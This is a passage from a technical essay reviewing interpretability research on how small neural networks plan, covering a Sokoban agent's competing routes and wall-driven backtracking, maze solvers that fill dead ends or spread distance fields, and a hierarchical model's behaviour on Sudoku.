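The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only where they can't continue straight. Negative values at walls and targets stop the routes from growing.

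Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of these kernels by strengthening them. In levels with long zig-zag corridors, the original network fails on boards of 16 × 16 squares or more, because activation fades along a long route. After they multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved such levels up to 25 × 25.

Two routes for the same box can grow side by side, and the network selects one through a winner-takes-all mechanism. On each square, the channel for each of the four directions has a positive connection to itself and negative connections to the other three. The result passes through a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which pushes values towards 0 or 1.

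A toy version shows how quickly this can settle a near-tie. "Down" starts at 1.00 and "right" at 0.90. Each round replaces "down" with σ(8 × (down − right)) and "right" with σ(8 × (right − down)).

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without the subtraction, "down" becomes σ(8 × down) and "right" becomes σ(8 × right), and both stay above 0.99. The factor of 8 is invented, and the real network has many more connections, but cutting its inhibition should have the same effect.

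### One box, two equally good routes

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where the box has two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. They tracked the sum of two channels, one for boxes moving down and one for boxes moving right. Moves are numbered from 0, and the ticks within each move are numbered from 0 to 2.

| Move and tick | What the two channels show |
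|---|---|
| Move 0, tick 1 | Both routes are visible. "Down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's square. |
| Move 0, tick 2 to move 1, tick 1 | The kernels extend both routes from the box and from the target. |
| Move 1, tick 2 | "Down" wins on the box's square. |
| Move 2, tick 1 | The extension of the routes ends. |

They then set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero and ran the level again. This time both routes remained active. So the network had been suppressing the second route, which would not have faded by itself.

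This is good evidence for two candidate plans in one hidden state. It avoids the main weakness of the probe studies because the two routes serve the same box and the readout can show both. It is less clear how complete the routes were. Most of what appears at move 0 comes from the kernels that respond to the box and the target, and these mark only a few squares around each. The choice on the box's square came two ticks before the routes stopped growing, so the network may have rejected the second route while it was still incomplete.

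The two routes were equally good. The network picked "down" because the positive connection from "down" to itself is stronger than the one from "right" to itself, and this broke the tie. A level like this can't show whether the network recognizes the better route when one exists.

After 19 million of the two billion training moves, the channels for different directions already inhibited each other through negative connections. These connections then grew stronger without changing their pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, but they report the cutting experiment only for the original network.

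### A race between a long route and a short one

If two routes grow at the same time and the first to connect box and target suppresses the other, the network should usually choose the shorter route without measuring length. A route that still lacks m squares and grows by r squares per tick is complete after m/r ticks. If a 7-square route and a 13-square route both start from nothing and grow at the same speed, the 7-square route finishes first and suppresses the other.

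Giving the long route a head start distinguishes between the two explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues used a level on which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's hidden state at the start, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both, then kept the long one and removed the short one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network kept the short one.

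In the first run, activation along the two routes arrived at the same time, and the network chose the long route because its activation was higher. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the kernels for going straight. In the second run, a difference of one square was enough to make the network choose the short route. Six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6 points, so a network that compared the two routes by expected reward should have chosen the short one both times.

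Unlike the level with equal routes, this test shows that two nearly complete rivals can coexist in the hidden state, that both keep growing, and that the winner depends on which is ahead. But Taufeeque and colleagues put the routes there themselves. On an ordinary level, a rival that lags six squares behind may lose long before it gets within two squares of the target. The test covers one level and two starting states, and it doesn't measure how often the network develops rival routes on its own.

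### Two directions on one square

In Sokoban, a single consistent plan can include both "down" and "right" on the same square, because two boxes may have to cross it at different times or one box may cross it twice. High values for both directions are therefore not enough to identify rival plans.

The network's short-term path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and its long-term channels predict moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at cases in which one box leaves a square in one direction and another box later leaves it in a different direction. The long-term channel for the second move is active well before the first move happens, while the short-term channel for the second move becomes active only after the first move.

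They traced one such handover through the gates. While a move to the right is due on a square, the short-term "right" channel keeps the j gate of the short-term "down" channel near zero, which blocks the long-term "down" signal. Once the box has moved right, the inhibition ends, and the long-term signal turns on the short-term "down" channel. The network carried out both moves in the planned order, but to someone who looked only at the short-term channels, the switch from "right" to "down" would look like a change of plan.

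Winner-takes-all operates only between short-term channels, which lets the network store later moves without suppressing them. Checking which channels are active is therefore a fairly good test for rival plans. Two directions in the short-term channels of one square are in conflict, while one in a short-term channel and one in a long-term channel may be moves planned for different times. In the level with equal routes, the two directions are rivals by this test, since both are in short-term channels, and they are alternative first moves for the same box.

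That experiment also leaves open the previous section's question of whether this network keeps a dormant copy of a rejected route. The picture adds up only two short-term channels, so it would not show a trace of the losing route in the long-term channels, where nothing would suppress it.

### Why probes would miss a runner-up

Taufeeque and colleagues found no simultaneous plans in the same network in 2024, but their probes, like those of Bush and colleagues, allowed only one direction per square.

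The labels make this worse. Suppose the network always goes down when "down" is at 1.0 and "right" is at 0.9. Every such example carries the label "down", so the probe does best by giving "right" a low score. Further along the losing route, no box passes, so the correct label there is "never", and training penalizes the probe for drawing an arrow. The scores behind the arrows will therefore tend to understate the rival route too. Probes can show a route that the network later abandons, as several examples have shown, because the currently favored route looks much like one that the agent will carry out. They are much worse at showing the second route at the same moment.

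Taufeeque and colleagues met the same problem when they checked their channel labels. They predicted each channel's activations from the agent's later moves, and for the box channels the correlation between predicted and actual values was only 66.4%. They list rejected alternative plans among the things this comparison can't capture.

The 2024 study also left out the first five moves of every level when fitting and testing its probes, because the plan is still forming then. On the level with equal routes, the network settles on one route by move 2. The probes were therefore never fitted or tested on the period when rival plans are most likely. Better readouts can avoid these problems, but the 2024 result provides little evidence about whether rival plans exist early in a level.

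### Is the network searching?

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had not found simultaneous plans, and they could not find a representation of each plan's value with a probe. The number of thinking steps the network needed for a level also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. However, they noted that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

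The channel analysis undermines the argument from missing plans, because it shows that on at least one level the network generates two partial plans at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues list this winner-takes-all mechanism under "Value function (plan selection)" in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion, which is slightly looser than the 2024 definition.

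It is harder to say whether the network evaluates its plans. A route's activation does depend on its prospects, since targets strengthen it and obstacles weaken it. In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. But they note that activation, unlike a value function, doesn't fall with the number of moves, even though each move reduces the reward. The network's preference for short routes comes from the race instead. Some choices remain unexplained, since moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can affect which plan wins.

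This network searches if search means any selection among candidates. A stricter definition requires comparing expected outcomes, so the network would have to prefer the better of two complete routes, which it did not do in the test with routes of 13 and 7 squares. I put more weight on the narrower result that two candidate routes for one box can be present together and that inhibition removes one of them.

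That result does not explain how the network changes plans. On the level with equal routes, neither route had a clear lead before "down" won, and in the race the winning route never had to overtake an established leader. Mutual inhibition helps whichever route is ahead, so a change of plan requires something else to weaken the leading route. In this network, the negative values that spread back from walls can weaken it.

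## What happens when a route in the Sokoban network hits a wall

The strongest evidence for commit-and-undo comes from the same network that briefly held two equal routes for one box. On a level that *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) calls the "backtrack level", a route grows from the target, hits a wall and weakens. A second route then grows from an earlier fork and solves the puzzle. The cause of this change is clearer than in any of the probe studies, because intervening at the wall can stop it. It is much less clear whether the second route already existed when the first failed.

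### A route through three decision squares

The level measures 20 × 20 squares, twice the width of the training boards. Convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but the feedforward part that turns the hidden state into a move cannot. For large boards, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore keep the layers that build the plan and replace the feedforward part with a linear probe of 135 weights, which predicts the network's next move with 77.9% accuracy.

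At the start of move 1, one stretch of route is growing forwards from the box and another backwards from the target, and the network has to join them. The backward stretch passes three squares, D1, D2 and D3. This sketch shows their order but not their positions on the board:

```
target ---- D1 ---- D2 ---- D3 # wall      (first route)
             \
              . . . . . . . . ---- box     (second route)
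```

This stretch grows backwards, so its arrows point against the direction of growth. At D1 it can continue upwards (the box would later come down) or turn left (the box would arrive moving right). Because the kernels favour going straight, "down" gets far more activation than "right", and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects it. As Taufeeque and colleagues describe it, the choice doesn't depend on where either route leads. It is like a depth-first search that always tries going straight first.

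The route hits a wall at D2 and turns, continuing in a channel for boxes that move right. It hits another wall at D3, where negative activation appears and spreads back towards D2. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this weakens "down" at D1 and allows "right" to become active. The backward stretch then grows in the new direction until it meets the stretch from the box.

Taufeeque and colleagues' conference slides show the route at D3 at tick 1 of move 5 and the successful route at tick 1 of move 9, which is 12 ticks, or 36 layer computations, later. Since a route can grow by one square each time a layer runs, the network probably had time to send the negative values back and then build a new route from nothing. But 12 ticks would also be enough if half of the new route was already there.

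### How a wall produces a failure signal

The network's input showed the wall at D3 from the first tick, but the route still grew towards it. The equation for a layer's output, h = o · tanh(c), may explain why the wall mattered only later. Activation builds up in the memory c as a route extends onto a square, while the output gate o is strongly negative on walls. The more strongly a route extends onto a wall, the more negative the output there becomes. With illustrative numbers, if o is −0.9 at the wall, the output is only −0.09 when c is 0.1, but −0.81 once an arriving route has raised c to 1.5.

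The network needs no separate mechanism to send this value back. A kernel multiplies positive and negative activations alike, so if it passes on 90% of a square's activation, +0.8 becomes +0.72 on the next square and −0.8 becomes −0.72. The backward kernels built the route from D1 to D3, and the forward kernels carry the negative value in the other direction. On the backtrack level, the effect must reach past the turn at D2 to the fork at D1, which is further than the last few steps that Taufeeque and colleagues mention in their abstract.

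That last stretch is the least well documented. The pictures after move 1 show only the channel that marks boxes moving right, while the part of the route between D1 and D2 is in the channels for boxes moving down. So the pictures can show the negative values leaving D3, but not how far the "down" value at D1 fell, or whether it fell to zero before the "right" value began to rise.

An earlier maze network from the same research programme, described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, also spreads negative marks back to a fork, though in a simpler setting.

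### Making the wall positive

To test whether the negative values cause the retreat, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, so that −0.8 would become +0.8. The network no longer withdrew the route. At the tick when it normally has the correct solution, it was trying to join the two stretches straight through the wall.

This shows that the sign of the activation at the wall determines whether the route survives. However, making the values positive did more than remove the failure signal, which setting them to zero would also have done. It gave the route new support inside the wall, which the extension kernels could then carry further. Some of the route's persistence may come from that support.

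Bush and colleagues did roughly the reverse with their separately trained network, adding a wall during a level to block a route the agent had already planned. The agent then formed a new plan. An obstacle is therefore enough to make the network abandon an established plan, but their probes cannot show whether negative values caused the change, because the probe output is "never" both for squares the network has ruled out and for squares it has not considered.

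One specially built level gives little evidence of how often this happens. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore took transitions in which the network was withdrawing a plan, drawn from 512 levels, and made the same change to the walls. The change prevented the withdrawal in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels.

These figures come only from cases in which a plan was already weakening, so they measure how much the withdrawals depend on negative values at walls. They don't measure how often the network withdraws a plan, so a high figure doesn't mean that it backtracks on most levels. They also cover only what happened to the old plan, so a withdrawal would count the same whether the network already had a finished alternative or had to start again.

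The difference between the two figures fits what is known about the channels. A route in the short-term channels can also be weakened by winner-takes-all competition, which changing the walls does not prevent. Short-term channels also change more as the agent plays. When the agent or a box moves, the network detects its new position and erases the completed move by adding activation of the opposite sign. Both effects matter less in the long-term channels, so obstacles are a more important reason for a plan to disappear there.

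In about half of the short-term cases, then, something other than the sign of the activation at the walls was enough to remove the plan. In some of these, a competing plan may have suppressed the leading one, as reweighting requires, but the percentages don't show how many.

### Routes that the network fails to withdraw

A program that backtracks deletes the failed choice. Taufeeque and colleagues write that a plan's value in this network is "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment". A failed route therefore disappears only if the negative contributions outweigh whatever still supports it.

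This balance can fail on enlarged levels. On a 40 × 40 version of the backtrack level, the original network fails because its plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. With strengthened kernels, it solves the level, as it did the zig-zag corridors. But when strengthening multiplies the weights by 1.4, the plan on an enlarged level can get stuck in a loop, and the network doesn't abandon the wrong route.

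If a route keeps 90% of its activation from one square to the next, about 21% (0.9¹⁵) is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 would raise the gain per step to 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so the activation would grow until the tanh limited it. That helps a correct route reach a distant box, but it also lets a wrong route sustain itself after the original reason for it has gone. In a closed loop, the activation returns to its starting point and reinforces itself, and if the loop doesn't push into a wall, no new negative values form. The fading that prevents the original network from solving large levels may therefore help it discard wrong routes on small ones.

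Commit-and-undo requires the network to be able to remove a plan that has failed. These cases show that detecting an obstacle and removing a plan are separate abilities. They also make it unlikely that the network has a general mechanism for starting over, since such a mechanism should work however strong the route is.

### Was the second route there during the detour?

If reweighting explains the backtrack level, the route that leaves D1 in the other direction must already have existed while the first route was on its way to D3. Taufeeque and colleagues seem to describe something different. They say that when "down" weakens, the alternative at D1 can activate and the search then proceeds along it, which would mean that this route was not yet a complete candidate plan.

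Commit-and-undo fits the sequence better. A failure signal travels back along the failed route, and growth resumes at an earlier fork. The network even seems to undo the route in roughly reverse order, because the negative values reach the most recent squares first. But the strict version also requires that no part of the second route existed as an alternative until the first was gone, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not report the strength of "right" at D1 during the detour.

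Some of the evidence also supports single-plan editing. The stretch from the target to D1 and the one growing from the box both survive, and only the connection between them changes, so a comparison of the plans before and after might suggest a local repair. But a network that only edited its plan would look for a way around the obstacle at D3. This network dropped a two-leg detour and reopened a choice it had made before either leg. The two stretches survive because it plans from both ends.

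A rival route could have survived unseen. The biggest problem for commit-and-undo is that the pictured channel for "right" is long-term. A long-term trace of "right" at D1 could have escaped the inhibition there, and the extension kernels might have lengthened that trace into a route. The network has six channels for boxes moving right, two of them long-term, and a low value in one does not rule out a higher value in another.

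In their informal notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues also mention a few that may store alternative routes. One long-term channel "seems to have alternate paths as well", and removing it leads to slightly longer solutions on some levels. According to the notes, another channel represents, among other things, all possible paths to targets. Some of the other notes end in question marks, and none of them concerns the backtrack level. Still, they are a reason not to conclude that the network had no rival route just because the published pictures don't show one.

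The network seems less likely to keep a dormant copy of a rejected route in the memory c. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that memory with its average value at the start of every move, the share of levels solved fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the layers' outputs, the network solved no levels. So most of what the network carries from one tick to the next passes through the outputs, where the path channels are. A rejected route stored only in c could still matter on the harder levels, which may be the ones the network failed without that memory.

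### A mixed account

Taufeeque and colleagues don't say how much of the second route existed beforehand. A combination of two of the explanations seems to fit their evidence best. The leading route fails because of a signal from that same route, while the second remains at most as a suppressed first move, and the network builds the rest of it afterwards. This is an inference from the trace and the kernels, not a result that they report.

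The network needs no special memory for the suppressed first move. As long as the stretch from the target to D1 exists, the turn kernel keeps sending activation to "right" at D1 on every tick. "Down" inhibits it, so little or nothing appears in the short-term channels, and the extension kernels have nothing to lengthen. When "down" weakens, the same input is enough to make "right" active. The intact stretch and the turn kernel's weights, which apply on every square, together serve the purpose of the mark that ordinary backtracking leaves at a fork.

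A toy version with invented numbers shows the order of events at D1. Let the straight kernel support "down" with 1.0 and the turn kernel support "right" with 0.4, and let "down" inhibit "right" by half its own strength. Inhibition in the other direction is left out. If f is the strength of the failure signal that arrives from D3,

down = 1.0 − f  and  right = max(0, 0.4 − 0.5 × down)

| Failure signal f | Down | Right |
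|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The support for "right" is 0.4 throughout, as under reweighting, but its activation is zero until the failure signal arrives, so a readout of activations would show no rival during the detour. "Right" also appears before "down" has disappeared, so the network never has to pass through a state without a plan. The squares beyond D1 still get no activation from this, and the network has to extend the route there step by step, as under commit-and-undo.

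This is close to recursive best-first search, which keeps a rejected route's starting point and estimated cost but deletes the route itself. Unlike that estimate, the 0.4 reflects the general weakness of turns compared with straight lines, not anything about the second route. If a wall also blocked the second route a few squares beyond D1, the support for "right" would be the same until the network explored that way.

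In the level with two equal routes, the network extended both for several ticks, but those two directions started almost equal, whereas at D1 "down" is far ahead from the start. How much of a rival route the network builds may therefore depend on how long the two directions at the fork stay close. A near-tie would give both routes time to grow, while a clear lead for one would stop the other at its first square. If so, neither level is typical, and whether this network backtracks or holds parallel plans will depend on the board.

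The mixed account would be wrong if a long-term or combined channel contained the second route beyond D1 while the first was still heading for D3. The evidence needed to check this is missing. Researchers would need to record the activation in all the path channels for "right" on D1 and for the route on the squares beyond it, at every tick from the first choice at D1 until the new route connects. They would also need to record the turn kernel's input to D1, since activation alone cannot distinguish a suppressed move from an absent one. The trained network is public, so they could do this without training a new one.

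## Maze and Sudoku solvers: elimination, spreading fronts and single guesses

Unlike the Sokoban network, which has to choose moves, a maze solver only has to colour in the path. Researchers can sometimes write down the whole procedure it uses, so mazes are useful for checking what pictures of a network's intermediate states can prove. Such pictures can show several routes vanishing one after another even though the network never represented any of them as a plan.

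A network can compute in parallel without holding parallel candidate plans. It holds such plans only if its activations specify, for at least two routes with the same purpose, which squares or moves belong together. But a network can update 900 squares at once while each square stores only "not yet ruled out" or "eleven steps from the goal".

### Filling dead ends

Dead-end filling is a simple algorithm for mazes without loops. It starts with every open square switched on. In each round, it switches off every square that has only one neighbour still on, except for the start S and the goal G. Here is a maze with a dead end that itself forks:

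```
             C1 -- C2
            /
      A1 -- A2 -- A3
     /
S -- F
     \
      B1 -- B2 -- G
```

| Round | Switched off | Still on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | S, F, A1, A2, A3, C1, C2, B1, B2, G |
| 1 | A3, C2 | S, F, A1, A2, C1, B1, B2, G |
| 2 | C1 | S, F, A1, A2, B1, B2, G |
| 3 | A2 | S, F, A1, B1, B2, G |
| 4 | A1 | S, F, B1, B2, G |

The algorithm never explored the wrong branches. The mark on A2 means only that A2 still has two open neighbours, and nothing in memory connects S, F, A1 and A2 into a way of reaching G. A drawing of these rounds still resembles backtracking, because the maze seems to begin with several candidate routes and the wrong ones then shrink from their tips back to the fork, in the order in which a depth-first search would retract them. But the marks here only disappear, whereas under commit-and-undo a route must grow before the network withdraws it,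 as the failed route did in the Sokoban network.

At least one trained network comes close to this procedure. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested DT-Net, a recurrent convolutional network that an earlier group had trained on loop-free 9 × 9 mazes. On 143,000 test mazes, its answers matched those of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. The two also make the same mistake on mazes with loops. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling leaves the whole loop in its answer, and DT-Net does the same. Matching answers don't prove that the network follows the same steps, but Knutson and colleagues cite earlier work with some evidence that it does.

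*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) describes a far smaller model, CRAM, that learned dead-end filling. It assigns an *energy*, a single number, to every way of switching the squares on and off. Training lowers the energy of correct solutions and raises that of boards that differ from them in one square. To solve a maze, the program switches on all open squares, then repeatedly switches a random square among those whose change would lower the energy. On 30 × 30 mazes with a single path, each change switched off one dead-end square. With 18 learned weights, the model solved all 1,000 test mazes.

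This model finds the path by elimination, starting with everything on and stopping when no single change lowers the energy further. It does not compare routes and pick the one with the lowest energy. On every maze that Hoover and colleagues used during development, a board with no path had lower energy than the correct solution, so the model finds the path only because of where it starts and when it stops.

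### Where maze solvers stop working

Dead-end filling uses the same rule on a maze of any size but needs more rounds on a larger one. DT-Net can also solve larger mazes by running for more rounds. It trained only on 9 × 9 mazes, but when Knutson and colleagues ran it for 3,000 rounds, it solved all 100 test mazes of size 99 × 99.

In all the training mazes, the start square had exactly one neighbour. Allowing it to have more, a much smaller change, reduced DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling would have solved these mazes, so the network has learned something that matches the algorithm on familiar mazes but differs from it on others. Accuracy also fell steeply on mazes with loops, and running the network for more than 30 rounds didn't help.

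Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes that included some loops. Even a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their behaviour to a known algorithm. It is therefore unknown how these networks handle complete rival routes, which can exist only in mazes with loops because a loop-free maze has only one path between start and goal.

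DT-Net also shows that a hidden state can keep changing after the plan has settled. After 3,000 rounds, its state usually alternated between two points, on 79 of 100 mazes of 9 × 9 squares and on all 100 of 39 × 39. Each maze has only one path and DT-Net solved them correctly, so the two states must differ in something that doesn't affect the answer. Alternating activations alone therefore don't show that a network is switching between two plans.

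### Spreading fronts and distance fields

Mazes with loops need a way to choose between the two sides of a loop. One solution is to send a front outwards from the goal and record how far it has travelled when it reaches each square. From any square, an agent then only has to step to a neighbour that is closer to the goal. In this maze, a wall separates A2 from B1:

```
A1 -- A2 -- A3
|           |
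F --- B1 -- G
|
S
```

The front reaches A3 and B1 in the first round, A2 and F in the second, and A1 and S in the third. Dead-end filling would remove nothing here, but the distances decrease along the path from S through F and B1 to G.

Ponulak and Hopfield (2012), in *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity*, simulated path planning with model neurons that each respond to one place. Stimulating the neurons for the target location starts a wave in which every neuron fires once. As the wave passes, the connections between neighbouring neurons change to favour activity in the direction the wave came from. The simulated animal follows these connections to the target.

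Ponulak and Hopfield call this parallel exploration of alternative routes. That is a fair description of the wave, but the network ends up with only one direction at each place, so it has no alternative routes to compare later. In one of their environments, two corridors led from the target to the animal, and the wave arrived through the upper one first. Neurons that have just fired cannot fire again for a while, so the wave from the lower corridor could not enter the animal's branch. With several targets, each region likewise belongs to the wave that reached it first, and the network can favour a more valuable target by starting its wave earlier.

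Hoover and colleagues added a similar field to their energy model for mazes with loops, on which dead-end filling alone solved none of the test mazes. Each open square gets a hidden value z, which the model updates by the rule

z ← (sum of the neighbours' z, plus 1 at the goal) / m

where m is a learned number greater than 4. A square d steps from the goal first gets a nonzero value after d + 1 updates, and more distant squares settle at lower values. The table shows the settled values in the small maze for m = 5, scaled so that the goal has a value of 1.

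| Square | Steps to G | Settled value | Neighbour with the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 0.210 | G |
| A3 | 1 | 0.209 | G |
| F | 2 | 0.048 | B1 |
| A2 | 2 | 0.046 | A3 |
| A1 | 3 | 0.019 | F |
| S | 3 | 0.010 | F |

Each square thus points towards one neighbour, and the pointers form a tree that leads to the goal. The answer layer starts only after the field has settled, with all open squares on, and prunes the tree from its tips. Here A1 and A2 would switch off first, since no square points to them once A1 has chosen F. A3 would follow, leaving S, F, B1 and G on. The full model has 29 learned numbers and solved 999 of 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs. All three runs failed on the same maze, where the six squares of a dead end kept one another switched on, rather like the closed loops in which the Sokoban network's plan got stuck.

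The field contains one number per square rather than a list of routes. Every maze that Hoover and colleagues checked during development had at least 512 equally short paths, so a model that listed them would have needed hundreds of entries. A learned preference for certain directions breaks the ties.

Suppose a wall now closes B1. Once the field has settled again, F points to A1 and A1 points to A2, while A2 and A3 still point where they did before. A readout that follows the pointers from S would show a complete change from route B to route A. But the network only updated its estimates, which determine the route. It did not withdraw one route and build another, and it had not held route A as a rival, because until then A1 pointed back towards F. The three explanations of a change of plan all assume that the network represents routes, which a distance field does not do.

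The researchers designed the hidden layer to settle into such a field, so the model shows how little a network needs to solve these mazes, but it doesn't show what a larger network learns by itself. Still, a correct path through a maze is weak evidence that a network has considered candidate plans.

### A path that appears all at once

In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) studies a diffusion-style image generator that starts from a picture of an unsolved maze instead of random noise and changes it step by step into a picture with the path in red. Medeiros followed 20 mazes over 50 steps and measured how much of the correct path was visible. Medeiros detected none of the path during the first 68% of the process, 24.8% of it at 70%, and nearly all of it at 72%. The beginning, middle and end of the path appeared at the same step in all 20 mazes. Medeiros compares this to a sudden insight and concludes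 that the model finds the solution as a whole.

The way the model learned to draw offers a simpler explanation. Its training pictures are blends of the unsolved maze x₀ and the solution x₁:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

A path square starts out white, with red, green and blue all at 1, and ends up red, with green and blue at 0. Halfway through, green and blue are at 0.5, and at t = 0.70 they are at 0.30. If the measurement counts a pixel as red once these values drop below about 0.3, the entire path will cross the threshold at nearly the same moment in every maze, however the model found it. This would fit the observed timing, since the path appeared at exactly 70% in all 20 mazes, regardless of size or shape. Medeiros also describes faint pink along the whole path during the first few steps, long before the measurement detected it.

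The model drew paths almost as accurately with five steps as with a hundred. This suggests that it works out most of the path in its first pass through the network and uses the remaining steps to fade in the colour. Learning how it finds the path would require looking at the layers inside that first pass. Because each maze has only one path, the 20 samples couldn't have shown a choice between rival routes.

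### A contested case: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku

HRM is larger than these maze solvers, and researchers disagree about how it works. In each round it updates a low-level state four times and a high-level state twice. An output layer can then turn the high-level state into a complete grid.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* bases its accounts of parallel exploration in mazes and backtracking in Sudoku on these decoded grids. The maze account would fit a drawing of dead-end filling equally well. The Sudoku pictures mark cells that break a rule and cells that have changed since the previous picture, so a reader can see digits appear, conflict and get replaced. The reader would also need to see the grid return to an earlier choice to identify backtracking.

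In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu examined the network's error on single puzzles. It typically drops to a fairly low level, stays there for many rounds and then falls to zero almost at once. The average error over many puzzles falls smoothly from round to round because this final drop comes in different rounds for different puzzles.

This weakens one argument for single-plan editing. Rodrigues and Kang report a steady fall in wrong cells, but this too is an average. They also gave the network its own high-level state from a later round, which raised cell accuracy by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 puzzles. Either gradual repair or sudden jumps at different times would produce both results.

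Ren and Liu explain the long plateaus by wrong fixed points. They describe a puzzle with two states that attract nearby states, one decoding to the correct grid and the other to a wrong one. When they started the network closer to the correct state, it reached the solution in one or two rounds. When they started it closer to the wrong one, it stayed there for many rounds or for good. To see why a wrong grid can be so stable, they counted its conflicts:

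conflicts = sum of max(0, count − 1)

Here "count" is how often a digit occurs in a row, column or 3 × 3 box, and the sum covers all digits and all of these units. A row with two 5s and three 7s contributes 1 + 2 = 3. Between the wrong state and the correct one, the number of conflicts rises slightly before falling to zero. A network that only took steps that reduce conflicts would therefore get stuck, though Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM does this.

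They call the two states "rival attractors". An attractor is a state that the network could settle into. The weights and the puzzle determine where both attractors lie, but the activations are at only one place at a time. Two attractors therefore show that the network could settle on either answer, not that its hidden state contains both. It would contain both only if a single state encoded two digits for the same cells.

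The error curves give some evidence against gradual reweighting. The error depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct digits. If that probability rose gradually while the wrong digits still led, the error should decline before the jump, but it stays roughly flat. A gradual shift could still happen within a single round, between the network's internal updates, or in parts of the hidden state that do not yet affect the output.

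HRM isn't a convincing example of editing either. Ren and Liu gave it Sudoku grids with only one row or even one cell missing. A network that repairs a grid locally should solve these easily, but HRM kept the correct solution stable on only about 75% of them and sometimes overwrote cells that were already right. Mixing partly solved puzzles into the training data fixed this, so the failures came from a gap in what the network had learned. But the original network solved many very hard puzzles despite this gap, so it can hardly have relied on a general skill of repairing nearly finished grids.

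Ren and Liu renamed the digits of each puzzle to create nine equivalent versions, ran the network on each and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the improved training data and votes from several saved versions of the network raised it to 96.9%. The renamed puzzles are logically identical, so a systematic search should do equally well on all of them. The gain therefore supports Ren and Liu's view that the network makes one guess per run and that the guess depends on where it starts. Here the candidate solutions exist in separate runs, and the researchers compare them outside the network.

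CRAM starts four copies of a Sudoku with random digits in the empty cells. In each copy, it repeatedly picks a cell with unusually high energy and draws a new digit for it, favouring digits that lower the energy. It stops as soon as one copy's energy is as low as a real solution's. Each copy is a clear case of single-plan editing, since it has one complete grid, changes one cell at a time and keeps no record of earlier choices. The method solved 99.996% of the test puzzles, which people might expect to require backtracking. Success on hard Sudokus is therefore weak evidence of which process a network uses.

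Two findings by Rodrigues and Kang are consistent with the network working on one solution at a time. When they replaced the high-level state with one from a different puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle's solution, and cell accuracy fell by about 61 percentage points in the fifth round and 67 in the last. In a sample of 200 puzzles, the high-level state stabilised on those the network solved and kept oscillating on those it failed. The oscillation suggests that in many failures the network moves between states, so getting trapped at one wrong fixed point may explain only some failures.

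### The same model on mazes

On mazes, the network's answer changes much less after the early rounds than it does on Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang found that 24.7% of the decoded grids showed a valid path after the first round and 88.7% after the second, before the share levelled off near 93%. Ren and Liu likewise report that the network nearly always finds the solution very early and that long plateaus followed by a jump are rare. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) see the same contrast in the score the network uses to decide when to stop, which changes early on mazes and over more rounds on Sudoku.

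If the network explores several paths, it must therefore do so mostly in the first round or two. The low figure after the first round doesn't settle this, because Rodrigues and Kang count a path as valid only if it connects start and goal, avoids walls and has no branches. A grid with a leftover side branch fails whether the branch was a candidate route or a dead end the network had not yet eliminated. Miyanishi and Morimura decoded grids from within the first round, but they treat such pictures as sanity checks, not causal evidence.

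Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether the network uses what probes can read. Their probes judged from the high-level state whether the decoded path was valid with 95.7% accuracy, and from the low-level state with 92.1%. They then removed the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, from the activations h:

h ← h − (h · w) w

This affected the network's answers no more than removing a random direction did. The result is a useful warning, but the probes scored only slightly better than one that always answered "valid" would, since about 92% of the final paths are valid. A network can also store a path without encoding whether it is valid, so removing that information is a poor test of how the network represents the route.

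Replacing an entire state had a much larger effect. When the researchers inserted another maze's low-level state from the fifth round onwards, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. Swapping the high-level state had little effect until the last round, when it lowered the share by 26 points. The route therefore depends on the recurrent states, and much of the intermediate information is in the low-level one. But a swap replaces everything in the state at once, so it cannot distinguish a leading route from a rival.

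### Agents that walk through a maze

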